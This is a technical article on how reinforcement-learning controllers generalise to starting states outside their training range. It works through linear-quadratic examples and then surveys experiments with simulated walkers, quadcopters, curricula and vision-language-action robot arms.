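First, let A be the identity matrix, so that an uncontrolled state stays where it is. Suppose that at some point in training, A + K multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by c. An episode from (1, 0) goes to (a, 0) and then (a², 0), so the training cost is

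1 + a² + a⁴.

The factor c doesn't appear in the cost, so the gradient never changes it. The gradient also doesn't change the two entries of K that would mix the coordinates. One acts only on the second coordinate, which is always zero. The other would send a small amount ε of the first coordinate into the second, but this adds only terms in ε² to the cost, so the slope at ε = 0 is zero.

Training with small steps therefore brings a from 1 to 0 and leaves c at 1. The cost from (1, 0) falls from 3 to its optimum of 1. A state that starts at (0, 1) still stays there, at a cost of 3, however long training continues.

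Now let A swap the two coordinates. Without control, (1, 0) goes to (0, 1) and back again. Let a be the factor on the way out and b the factor on the way back, so that an episode goes from (1, 0) to (0, a) and then (ab, 0). The training cost is

1 + a² + a²b².

This time both factors appear. The other two entries of A + K again contribute only squared terms or higher, so they stay at zero. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the factors change at the rates

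da/dt = −2a(1 + b²) and db/dt = −2a²b.

Dividing the first rate by the second gives da/db = (1 + b²)/(ab), or

a da = (1/b + b) db.

Integrating both sides gives a²/2 = ln b + b²/2 + a constant. Both factors start at 1, so the constant is zero. The factor a always shrinks at a rate of at least 2a, so it tends to zero, and b ends where

ln b + b²/2 = 0,

which is at b ≈ 0.753. From (0, 1), the trained system goes to (0.753, 0) and then to zero, at a cost of 1 + b² ≈ 1.57.

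The factor b stops changing before it reaches zero because its slope, 2a²b, goes to zero as a² does. Early in training, the controller handles (1, 0) badly, so the state still reaches the second coordinate and the controller learns from it. Once the controller handles (1, 0) well, the state no longer reaches that coordinate during training.

The drop in cost from 3 to 1.57 has two parts. Even if the controller had learned nothing about (0, 1), the system would have carried that state to (1, 0), which the controller can bring to zero. That alone would reduce the cost to 2. The other 0.43 comes from the change in b.

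Larger steps give a different result. The slopes for a and b are initially 4 and 2, so a single step with a learning rate of 1/4 takes a to exactly 0 and b to 1/2. The training cost is then optimal, and the cost from (0, 1) is 1.25. A learning rate of 0.1 leaves b at about 0.70. The table compares these outcomes.

| System and controller | Cost from (1, 0) | Cost from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Either system, before training | 3 | 3 |
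| Identity, after training | 1 | 3 |
| Swap, zero action at (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Swap, gradient flow | 1 | 1.57 |
| Swap, one step with learning rate 1/4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Either system, best controller | 1 | 1 |

The training cost cannot tell the last five rows apart.

### From two coordinates to many

Razin and colleagues analyse systems of any dimension D over a finite horizon of H steps. Actions carry no penalty (R = 0). The action has as many coordinates as the state and B is invertible, so the controller can push the state in any direction. The training starts do not span the state space. Training begins from K = 0 and uses the exact gradient. For most of the results, Q is the identity and B preserves lengths. As in the example, the best controller takes every state to zero in one step.

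They measure extrapolation on a set U of unit-length states at right angles to one another and to all the training starts. In the example, U contains only (0, 1). They use two measures:

optimality measure = the average over U of the squared length of (A + BK)x

cost measure = the average cost from U minus the lowest possible cost

The first measure uses only the state after one step, and the second uses the whole episode. Both are zero for a perfect controller. Razin and colleagues' baseline controller is optimal on the training starts and takes no action on U. Dividing a trained controller's measure by the baseline's gives 1 for no extrapolation and 0 for perfect extrapolation. Gradient flow in the swap example scores b² ≈ 0.57 on both.

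Their first result is that if K starts at zero, it stays at zero in every direction orthogonal to all the states visited in training. Every term in the gradient ends with xᵀ for some visited state x, so the gradient is zero in those directions. If training never leaves the span of its starts, the optimality measure therefore equals the baseline's. This result holds for any B and any Q that makes no cost negative. When A and B are both identity matrices, training never leaves the span of its starts, whichever starts are chosen, so the optimality measure is always 1 and the cost measure is always H, which is 2 in the example.

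The second result covers a system that does lead outside the span. A moves the first coordinate to the second, the second to the third, and so on in a cycle, and training uses only the first coordinate as a start. If H is a multiple of D and the learning rate is 1/(H²/D + H), policy gradient reaches an optimal training cost, and both ratios are at most

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)².

For D = H = 2, this is 1/4, which matches the single step to b = 1/2.

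The proof depends on how many later costs each link in the cycle affects. With D = H = 5, the first link affects the cost at all five later steps, the second at four, and the last at one. The first gradient step removes the first link completely and then 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the other four. The average of the squared remainders is 0.30, well below the bound of 0.64. With D = 5 and H = 50, the trajectory goes round the cycle ten times, and the same calculation gives about 0.01. However, such a long horizon may be hard to train with.

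The choice of cost also matters. If the cost in the swap example counts only the first coordinate, it becomes 1 + a²b². This treats a and b alike, so they decrease together, and one step with a learning rate of 1/2 takes both to zero. Ignoring the second coordinate therefore produces a controller that handles (0, 1) perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove the same result for larger cycles.

Identity and cycle matrices are special cases, so their third result deals with random systems. The entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D. Training uses one start of length 1, and H is greater than 1. Write N for the product of all odd numbers up to 4H − 1. If the learning rate η is at most 1/(4DH(H − 1)N), then after one gradient step the average optimality measure is at most

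1 − ηH(H − 1)/D

times the baseline's average. For an individual random system, the ratio is at most 1 − ηH(H − 1)/(4D) with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as D is at least 1 + 6H(H − 1)N/δ and η is at most 1/(8D²H(H − 1)N). Both statements extend to several training starts at right angles to one another, although the second then needs a larger D.

The guaranteed improvement is tiny. For D = H = 5, N is about 655 million, and the largest permitted learning rate guarantees an average reduction of about one part in 65 billion. The result for individual systems needs at least 12,601 dimensions for 90% confidence, even with H = 2. Razin and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, and also that the theorem covers only one gradient step and does not apply to the cost measure.

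Their experiments show much larger effects. They trained controllers on identity, cycle and random systems with D = H = 5, using 20 random seeds for each setting. Controllers for the identity system did not extrapolate, while those for the cycle and random systems extrapolated substantially but imperfectly. A horizon of 8 improved the results, but training was unreliable with much longer horizons. The theory doesn't explain why controllers for random systems often extrapolated less than those for the cycle, or why making B and Q random as well improved extrapolation significantly.

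### Penalties and thin coverage

In ordinary linear regression, gradient descent from zero fits the data using the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Razin and colleagues show that this isn't true here. In the swap example, the trained K has two non-zero entries, −1 and b − 1, so the sum of their squares is 1 + (1 − b)². This is smallest at b = 1, where the controller takes no action at (0, 1). Gradient flow ends at b = 0.753 because the states it learns from, unlike regression data, change as K changes.

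A small penalty on the squared entries of K, a common way to improve generalization, would worsen it here. Training would still drive a almost to zero. The gradient of the training cost with respect to b would then nearly vanish, so the penalty would slowly return b to about 1, and the cost from (0, 1) would rise back to about 2.

The assumption that actions carry no penalty matters, because adding a penalty can leave only one optimal K, though it doesn't always. Razin and colleagues consider the cycle with R equal to the identity and no time limit. Instead of stopping the state in one step, the best controller now removes about 62% of it at each step and lets the rest move to the next coordinate. With two coordinates, (1, 0) goes to (0, 0.38), then (0.15, 0), and so on. This trajectory visits both directions, so only one K is optimal. In the identity system with the same penalty, the state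 keeps its initial direction as it shrinks, so infinitely many controllers remain optimal.

Starts that span the space may still cover some directions thinly. If the identity system is given a second training start at (0, 0.1), the slope for c becomes positive, but it is only 1% as large as it would be for a start at (0, 1) because costs are quadratic. Under gradient flow, c is still about 0.89 when a has fallen to 0.01. At that point the average training cost is within 1.5% of its minimum, while the cost from (0, 1) is 2.43. Enough further training would fix this, but a designer looking at the training cost would see little reason to continue. Fazel and colleagues' guarantee also weakens when the starts cover some direction thinly.

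### Falling pendulums and quadcopters

Razin and colleagues also tested neural controllers on two non-linear systems. They calculated the gradients by differentiating the equations of motion, so these experiments don't cover methods such as PPO, which estimates gradients from sampled episodes.

The first task was to bring a pendulum upright and keep it there. Training used two starts, both at rest, with the pendulum leaning about 29 degrees to one side or the other. The tests used five starts at rest much farther from upright, including one in which the pendulum hung straight down. In all five tests, the pendulum was within about 2.5 degrees of upright after 100 steps, or 5 simulated seconds. These results are from the controller with the median extrapolation score among five training runs.

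An untrained network applies almost no torque, so the pendulum falls from its training starts and swings past all five test angles. But it passes them at speed, and the tests begin at rest, so training may not have included the exact test starts.

To check that the training starts didn't force this result, Razin and colleagues trained another network of the same design, with a term added to the training objective that rewarded it for leaving the pendulum hanging down when it began from any of the five test starts. This network still balanced the pendulum from both training starts but left it hanging from all five test starts. A network can therefore fit the two training starts and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training did not produce such a network.

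The second task was to fly a small quadcopter to a height of 1 metre and hold it there. Training used seven starts at heights between 0.75 and 1.25 metres, and the first tests used five starts at 0.5 metres. Each episode lasted 50 steps, or one simulated second. The quadcopter finished within 5 centimetres of the target from three of the test starts and 13 centimetres away from a fourth. From the fifth, it ended at half the target height, tilted by about 40 degrees and falling at more than 3 metres per second. The fifth start was probably no harder than the others, because it was the mirror image of one from which the quadcopter had succeeded.

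Razin and colleagues describe the overall result as near-perfect extrapolation. Their score compares the controller with one trained to fly to the ground from the test starts, so a controller can score well and still fail from one start in five. A designer who cares about crashes would learn more from a success rate or a list of individual outcomes.

A second set of runs added five starts at 0.25 metres. From all five, the quadcopter was still falling at 1.4 metres per second or more when the episode ended. The controller in these runs also did worse than the first on the original five starts, finishing within 10 centimetres of the target from only two. Both controllers had the same training starts, so the difference came from the training run.

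An uncontrolled quadcopter falls straight down, so its early training episodes should cover lower heights but no new horizontal positions. Razin and colleagues nevertheless found that a controller trained mainly from starts half a metre to each side could fly to the target from as far as 1.25 metres away. It finished within 20 centimetres of the target from all five test starts, but it wasn't hovering steadily. In four cases it was tilted by about 30 degrees or more. Its final speed was highest, at about 3.5 metres per second, after the start in the middle of the training starts.

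A linear controller whose weights start at zero can learn to respond to a direction only if training visits it. A neural network does not have this strict requirement, because training it on one state changes shared weights that also affect its response to other states. Whether that helps depends on the task. Razin and colleagues conclude that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration than whether training passed through a state.

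A controller can also reach the target from a new start without acting efficiently. In *Co-state Neural Network for Real-time Nonlinear Optimal Control with Input Constraints* (2025), two versions of a neural controller both brought a system to zero from unseen starts at 20 and −10, so both would have a perfect success rate on those starts. However, the version with an additional continuity term in its training loss was much closer to the optimal action for starts above 5 and slightly further from it for starts below −5.

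### Learning the objective from demonstrations

The same gap appears when a learner infers a controller's objective by watching it. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil studied this problem in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (September 2026). Their expert solves an LQR problem at every step and applies only the first action of its plan. The learner knows A, B and the planning horizon, but not the expert's costs.

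Different cost functions can explain the same observed actions. Jin and colleagues prove that all such cost functions predict the same action at any state in the affine hull of the observed states. The affine hull of two points is the line through them, and that of three points not on a line is the plane through them. If the cost functions contain only squared terms, the guarantee extends to the span of the observed states. Outside these sets, Jin and colleagues can only give an upper bound on the prediction error. More demonstrations inside the hull don't help, because they add no information about the cost functions.

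The one exception is when the observer already knows the squared terms and lacks only the linear ones, which shift the expert's preferred state or action. The unknown part then adds the same constant to the action in every state, so a single exact observation is enough to predict the expert's action from any state. Correct prior knowledge about the form of the controller can therefore replace a wide range of starts.

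*Latent Linear Quadratic Regulator for Robotic Control Tasks* (2024) offers a small test of this idea on a non-linear system. It compares plain imitation with a controller that learns the structure of an LQR problem. Both learned to balance a pole on a cart from starts with the cart between −1 and 1 and the pole exactly vertical. The structured controller generalised better to a test start with the cart at 1.2 and the pole tilted by 0.1. The demonstrations probably did contain some tilt, because accelerating the cart tips the pole. One test start is too little to show how far the advantage extends.

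### Starts that lead to new states

Razin and colleagues hypothesise that designers could improve extrapolation by choosing training starts more carefully, and their theory suggests looking at where the system goes from each start. Suppose a system has three coordinates, and A swaps the first two and leaves the third unchanged. If training starts from (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the third coordinate stays at zero. Training from (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) also uses two starts but covers all three coordinates. In the random systems above, a single start is almost always enough, because its first D uncontrolled states span the whole space.

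Choosing starts for this purpose is harder in a non-linear task, where the controller may need some skill to reach the later states. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a four-stage task in which an agent that makes a control error has to repeat the current stage, which uses up part of its episode. Agents with a very limited internal representation did badly when they always started at the first stage. Temporarily starting them at all four stages improved their later performance from the first stage, even when the part of the network that encodes observations could not change. This shows that a learner can miss important states because it isn't yet good enough to reach them, but it isn't evidence about extreme starts, since the test start was an ordinary training start.

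In the parking task, no start within the training range can lead to a gap tighter than those in the range, because driving doesn't move the parked cars. A linear controller wouldn't need to train on tighter gaps. With the car in the same position and at the same angle, the state with an 11-metre gap is twice the state with a 12-metre gap minus the state with a 13-metre gap, so the controller's responses to the two wider gaps would determine its response to the narrower one. But getting out of a tight space takes a non-linear rule, and a network's actions in two gaps don't determine its actions in a third. The parking networks could therefore fail in a direction that their training starts already spanned.

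## Simulated walkers and arms started from wider ranges

In the standard physics benchmarks for reinforcement learning, a simulated body starts every episode in nearly the same pose. These bodies include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D, the four-legged Ant, and HalfCheetah, a flat running figure. The versions for the PyBullet simulator draw each starting joint angle from between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees either way.

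A body that has learned to walk repeats a cycle of poses, so nearly all the states in its later training lie on that cycle or on the short path into it from the starting pose. A policy can earn a top score by acting well only in those states. In several of these benchmarks, an episode also ends when the body falls, so the policy never practices getting up.

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* that learned controllers are usually scored from the same starts used in training. They compared seven variants of PPO on five tasks, each under four kinds of disturbance, such as sensor noise and changed physics. In 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance, the variants with higher training returns tended to be less robust. The study kept the distribution of starts fixed, so this is only indirect evidence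 about starting states.

### Simple policies and pushed walkers

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tested two simple kinds of policy on the benchmarks. The linear policy multiplies the observations by a matrix and adds a constant to get the motor torques. The RBF policy passes the observations through a few hundred sine waves with fixed random settings, and training adjusts only how it combines their outputs. Without exploration noise, the RBF policies beat the published neural-network scores on five of six tasks. The linear policy scored 5,234 on Walker, compared with 5,594 for the neural network.

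Despite the high scores, a small push made the walker fall, and it could not get up again. The swimmer could not turn back when its heading changed. Rajeswaran and colleagues call such policies "trajectory centric" because they work well only in the narrow region they tend to visit in training.

They then redesigned the tasks so that some walker episodes began with the body lying on the ground, and the swimmer and ant began with random headings. They also added reward terms for recovering, stopped ending episodes at a fall, and changed masses and motor strengths. They compared three training configurations for the walker and hopper: narrow starts with episodes that end at a fall, narrow starts with episodes that continue after a fall, and diverse starts with episodes that continue after a fall.

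In the test, every policy began from the same position and velocity. The walker and hopper received a half-second push along their direction of travel, and the swimmer's heading changed by up to 90 degrees. No policy had trained with such disturbances. Rajeswaran and colleagues measured how far each policy travelled and found that training from diverse starts was important for the best results.

The result bears on extreme starts even though the test starts were ordinary. These policies have no memory, so once a push ends, the episode continues exactly as if it had begun in the state where the push left the body. Pushing a walker therefore samples the states around its gait and tests which belong to its success set.

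If the reward and physics were otherwise the same, the difference between the last two configurations is due to the starting states. Rajeswaran and colleagues make the stronger claim that diverse starts are enough to train robust policies in these tasks. That is harder to accept, because a walker that starts on the ground also needs an episode that doesn't end while it is down and some reward for raising its torso.

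Diverse starts also made the choice of policy matter more. On the redesigned walker task, an RBF policy with 500 sine waves did best and a neural network came second. The linear policy could get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient.

### A throwing arm with multiplied starts

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports experiments that varied the number of training starts and the width of the test range. In the Thrower task, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau trained PPO policies on a fixed list of 1 to 100 random seeds, each determining one starting state, and tested them on 100 seeds. To widen the test range, they multiplied the starting state by a number m. The table gives average test returns, where values closer to zero are better.

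| Training seeds | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −95.5 | −97.2 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −77.9 | −78.4 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.6 | −54.7 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −53.7 | −54.1 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −49.2 | −51.4 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

Going from one training seed to five improves the return by about 48 points at m = 1. Making the test range up to 20 times wider changes the return by less than 6 points in any row of the table. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a wider range of starting states makes generalization harder, but the table clearly supports this only at m = 100, where every policy loses between 9 and 17 points.

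Almost all starts drawn from the widened ranges are extreme. If each coordinate is spread evenly around zero, making its range 5 times wider leaves it inside the training range one time in five. With ten such coordinates, all of them stay inside about once in ten million draws. The policies still worked, probably because m measures only relative width, and a tiny range can still be small after it is multiplied by 20.

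A harder version of the task has five randomly placed boxes, and the policy is told which one is the target. Five seeds were enough for good generalization with one box, but even 100 were too few with five boxes. The number of starts a policy needs therefore depends on how much the right behaviour differs from one start to another.

### Walkers with bent joints

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne used a width that has a physical meaning. They drew each joint's starting angle evenly from

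κ · (lowest angle the joint allows) to κ · (highest angle the joint allows),

so κ = 0 gives a single pose and κ = 1 uses every angle that the joints can reach. They trained policies with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and averaged ten runs per setting. The table compares policies trained on the narrow range with policies trained on the same range as the test.

| Body | κ in the test | Narrow training, narrow test | Narrow training, wide test | Wide training, wide test |
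|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 3,422 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,808 | 2,118 | 2,002 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 2,300 | 1,287 | 1,623 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 2,300 | 397 | 995 |
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,459 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 2,459 | 199 | 1,793 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 2,459 | 10 | 585 |

At κ = 0.3, the Walker2D policy trained on the narrow range loses about three quarters of its return. Training on the wider range avoids almost all of that loss, so these starts were mostly solvable and the narrow policy was brittle.

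HalfCheetah is an exception, since the narrowly trained policy did slightly better on the wide range than the policy trained there. Reda and colleagues note that HalfCheetah and Ant are naturally stable after they drop to the ground, so many different starts soon lead to similar states. Hopper and Walker2D have no such stability. (The published Hopper results for κ = 0.5 and κ = 1 are identical to two decimals, which suggests a copying error, so the table omits them.)

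The learning curves rose more slowly for most bodies as κ grew, and Walker2D's return at κ = 1 was 76% below its return from the usual pose. That drop has at least two possible causes. The policy may have learned less well, or a walker that starts with badly placed legs may fall whatever it does. Testing the widely trained policies from the usual pose would help separate the two. If they walked as well as the narrowly trained policies, most of the drop would come from the difficult starts.

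### Whether to widen early or late

Whether variation in the starting states helps or hurts can depend on its timing. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2016) trained a five-fingered hand with 24 joints to rotate a long object in its grip. Their method runs the current controller five times, fits a linear model to the motion at each time step, uses the model to improve the controller, and repeats the process about 15 times.

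In simulation, adding noise to the starting state from the first iteration severely hindered learning, but adding it from the tenth iteration onwards produced a much more robust controller. Kumar and colleagues tested starts with noise of up to 20% of the range of each state variable. The controller trained from a single start dropped the object in 4 of 20 trials, and the one trained with noise from the tenth iteration didn't drop it. If both had 20 trials and were equally reliable, there would be about a 5% chance that all four drops came from the first controller. The training noise was apparently only about 2.5%, so the second controller handled much larger disturbances than it had been trained on.

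A plausible reason for the early failure is that five trials from scattered starts provide too little data about any one path. By the tenth iteration, the controller can already guide slightly different starts onto similar paths, and the linear models describe all five trials reasonably well.

Reda and colleagues used the opposite order to solve another problem. When a policy outputs target joint angles instead of torques, Walker2D easily learns to stand still and collect the reward for not falling. They therefore trained it at κ = 0.3 for 180,000 steps before returning to the default starts. Holding still presumably earns little reward when the body starts off balance, which favors learning to step.

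From the beginning of training, the robot dog in *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started episodes at different stages of a jump: squatting, in the air, just before touchdown and after landing. This let the policy practise landing before it could take off. The standing starts were mostly deep squats at first and widened to all reasonable standing poses as performance passed set thresholds.

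### The argument for wider training starts

These results suggest a general remedy for brittle policies, which is to train them on a wider range of starts. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A designer can specify a wider range of starts that are physically possible and mostly solvable.
2. The policy can learn to succeed throughout that range.
3. The extra starts resemble the states that the policy will meet in use.

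If all three hold, the policy should succeed more often in use.

Specifying a range of joint angles takes one line of code, but generating valid starting positions for a hand gripping an object is much harder. Random positions often put a finger inside the object, which may cause wild, unphysical motion in the simulator. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) generated a large collection of starts before training a robot arm. They checked each for collisions, ran the simulator for a few steps to let things settle, and threw out the invalid ones.

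A physically valid start can still be unsolvable. To create starts near the goal, Yin and colleagues placed the object at its goal and knocked it loose with small random forces, much as the ParkBench curriculum drives a car out of its space. A way back is then likely but not certain, because an object can fall out of a place more easily than an arm can put it back. On a physical robot, someone usually has to set up every start by hand, so a wide range of starts is practical mainly in simulation.

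The premise that the policy can learn the range has the most evidence against it. Early noise stopped the robot hand from learning, Walker2D did badly at κ = 1, and the parking network's training score fell when its range grew to include tight gaps.

Yin and colleagues nevertheless trained with PPO on very diverse starts, with no curriculum and the same reward for every task. They mixed four kinds of start: the gripper somewhere in the workspace with the object on the table, the gripper close to the object, the object held in the air, and the object near its goal. Starts near the goal give the learner early successes. As its estimates of future reward improve, it can recognise promising states further from the goal, and the policy learns to link the stages. In a drawer task, the final policy flipped the drawer over and pushed it into the cabinet, rather than using the firm grasp shown in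 some of the starts.

This experiment's range includes easy starts as well as hard ones, whereas increasing κ adds mostly awkward poses. This may explain much of the difference in how well the policies learned. Yin and colleagues also needed many simulations running in parallel. They argue that large batches of experience keep the policy from forgetting what works while it still fails from many starts. Training from a wide range of starts is therefore feasible in some hard tasks, but it can require a lot of computing.

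Even when training goes well, the training starts may not resemble the states a controller meets in use. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes recovery policies that take over when a robot gets into trouble while learning a task. These policies were trained from starts aggressively randomized to imitate such trouble, and from those starts they stabilized two of the robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Go1, with high probability. But the paper warns that this test covers only states the designer sampled. A learning policy can also leave the robot face down, a position the designer's range excluded.

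The κ experiment has a similar limitation, because it varied joint angles but not speeds, and a walker that has just been pushed has unusual speeds too. Still, training starts don't have to match the states that follow a push exactly to be useful. Rajeswaran and colleagues' walkers handled pushes better after training on starts that included lying on the ground, even though they were never pushed in training.

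If training from a wide range of starting states is impractical, a designer can sometimes narrow the range that the task policy meets. *Prepare Before You Act* (2025) does this by having a robot first rearrange an unfamiliar scene into one of several familiar "anchor" states. The paper's theoretical bound on the generalization gap shrinks as the states the policy meets become less varied. The method needs a scene that the robot can rearrange, so it would not help a car stuck between two parked cars.

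### Letting an algorithm choose the starts

In the examples so far, a person chose the range and decided when to widen it. In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm called the teacher picks the starting setups, or levels, that a student policy trains on. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes two common ways to score a level.

Regret is the best possible expected return on a level minus the student's own. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and nothing is random, regret is 1 at solvable starts where the student fails and 0 everywhere else. A teacher that picks high-regret starts therefore doesn't waste training time on unsolvable ones. Calculating regret requires knowing the best policy, so teachers use rough substitutes.

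Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on the level. It is 0.25 when the student succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The teacher therefore favours levels the student solves about half the time. But it won't choose a solvable level on which the student always fails until practice on other levels has brought some success there.

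*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares fourteen ways of choosing levels for five simulated four-legged robots. The levels differ in terrain rather than in the robot's pose. Eight numbers describe each level's slopes, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks, and a difficulty d scales them all, from flat ground at d = 0 to the full range at d = 1. A robot succeeds if it covers a set distance without falling. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, for six of the methods on two of the robots. The "mild" tests use random levels at d = 0.25, and the "new" tests use structured terrain, such as regular stairs, that no method trained on.

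| Training levels | Go1, mild | Go1, new | Barkour, mild | Barkour, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Easy only (d = 0.1) | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Terrain-CL: harder after success | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| SFL: high learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL: edited levels, estimated regret | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED: regret against a second student | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

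The first two rows show that including the test range in training can help very little. Easy training did better than uniform training in the mild tests, by 27 points on Go1 and 39 on Barkour. Yet uniform training can produce every mild test level, while easy training can produce only about one in 1,500 of them, because its limits on all eight numbers are 2.5 times closer to flat than the mild tests' limits.

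Mild levels are inside the support of uniform training but rare. All eight numbers fall within the mild range about once in 65,536 levels, and a training run of a billion steps uses roughly 104,000 levels, so it contains one or two mild levels. With M = 65,536, the density-ratio bound gives no useful guarantee. The robots trained this way spent most of their time on terrain that was too hard for them, which is probably a poor way to learn to walk.

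In the mild tests, methods that choose training levels did no better than easy levels alone, and ACCEL did worse on both robots. Choosing levels helped more on new terrain, where Terrain-CL beat easy training by 7 points on Go1 and 14 on Barkour. Terrain-CL, a standard method in legged robotics, gives each group of simulated robots a terrain and makes it harder when at least half of the group succeed.

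No method was best on every robot and test. Gilewicz and colleagues place a method in the top group if it is not significantly worse than the best one. Terrain-CL was in the top group in 13 of 20 combinations of robot and test, ACCEL in 11 and uniform training in none. With fourteen methods, five runs each and no correction for multiple comparisons, some of these placings could be due to chance. On Spot, one of the five robots tested, the choice of method made little difference in the mild test, where all fourteen scored between 14.1% and 17.9%.

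A curriculum over starts can also help a robot arm, but not equally in every task. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning after a single demonstration. With the objects moved by 10 centimetres, a curriculum raised the policy's success rate from 22.7% to 75.3% at putting two moka pots on a stove, but only from 14.0% to 28.7% in a task with a soup tin and a tin of tomato sauce. A policy trained on 50 human demonstrations, which covered a broader range of states, scored 76.0% and 68.7% on the same tasks.

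Gilewicz and colleagues chose the terrain ranges for the robot W01-TEK. On random terrain at full difficulty, the best of the fourteen methods succeeded in 43.5% of levels on that robot and 19.1% on Go1. No method exceeded 5.0% on the other three robots. Some of those levels may be unsolvable for these robots, so it is unclear from these figures how much a better curriculum could improve success rates.

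## Robot arms that fail when the arm or the objects start elsewhere

Many robot arms now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and outputs arm movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it to imitate people steering robots. They hope this broad training will help the arm cope with unfamiliar scenes. Several VLAs succeed in more than 95% of standard test episodes, but nearly all of them fail more than half the time when the arm starts in a different pose.

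### The standard LIBERO test

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles household objects. It has 40 tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The Long tasks take several steps, such as putting two tins in a basket. Each Long task comes with 50 human demonstrations, and the standard test runs 50 episodes per task.

Some tasks share a scene and differ only in their goal. Each task defines a region where each object can appear. The demonstrations and the standard test use the same regions, so the test's starting positions are new samples from within the training range.

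An experiment in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* indirectly suggests how much these starts vary. The researchers trained π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, to imitate one, three or five demonstrations of each Long task. Its average success rate from the standard starts was 33.5% with one demonstration, 56.3% with three and 78.1% with five. In the moka-pot task, the policy trained on one demonstration reached for the right pots but failed to grasp the second one when that pot's orientation changed.

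The standard starts therefore vary enough that a policy trained on only one of them fails, but a few demonstrations seem to cover much of the variation. Extra demonstrations also provide more examples of grasping, so better coverage of starts may not explain the whole improvement. With 50 demonstrations of each task, the training data probably include something close to every standard test start.

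### Changed poses and changed images

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) tested ten trained models on seven kinds of change, one kind at a time. Two of these change the starting state in a way that can require a different movement. One alters the arm's joint angles, and the other adds distracting objects or moves the target. Four others alter the camera's position, the lighting, the background textures or the noise in the images, and the last rewrites the instruction. A strict taxonomy could also count lighting and textures as starting state, because they are physically part of the scene, but the arm can make the same movements when they change.

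Fei and colleagues randomly changed the joint angles by magnitudes from 0.1 to 0.5. They give no unit, but simulators normally use radians, which would make the range about 6 to 29 degrees. If the hand is 60 centimetres out from the base and only the base joint turns, 0.1 radians moves the hand only 6 centimetres, but 0.5 radians moves it about 30, into quite another part of the workspace.

The table gives success rates in percent for five of the conditions.

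| Model | Standard | Arm pose | Object layout | Camera | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 43.7 | 72.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 57.9 | 91.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 66.4 | 73.0 |
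| Nora | 87.9 | 41.1 | 63.9 | 4.0 | 31.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 30.2 | 39.4 | 0.3 | 29.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 59.1 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 36.7 | 76.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 |

Averaged over the ten models, success falls from 91% to 31% when the arm starts in a different pose and to 28% when the camera is moved. Changing the lighting or the object layout has a much smaller effect, with success falling to 61% in each case. The standard score predicts these losses poorly. π0 and UniVLA score one point apart on the standard test, but UniVLA succeeds from half of the changed arm poses and π0 from one in fifteen.

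Changing the arm's starting pose also changes the images, because the arm appears somewhere else in the fixed camera's view and the wrist camera points at something else. A model might fail because it misinterprets the scene, or because it has never learned how to move from that pose. The camera results suggest these are different weaknesses. UniVLA and Nora almost always fail with a moved camera but succeed with 40 to 50% of the changed arm poses, whereas π0-fast succeeds much more often with a moved camera than with a changed pose.

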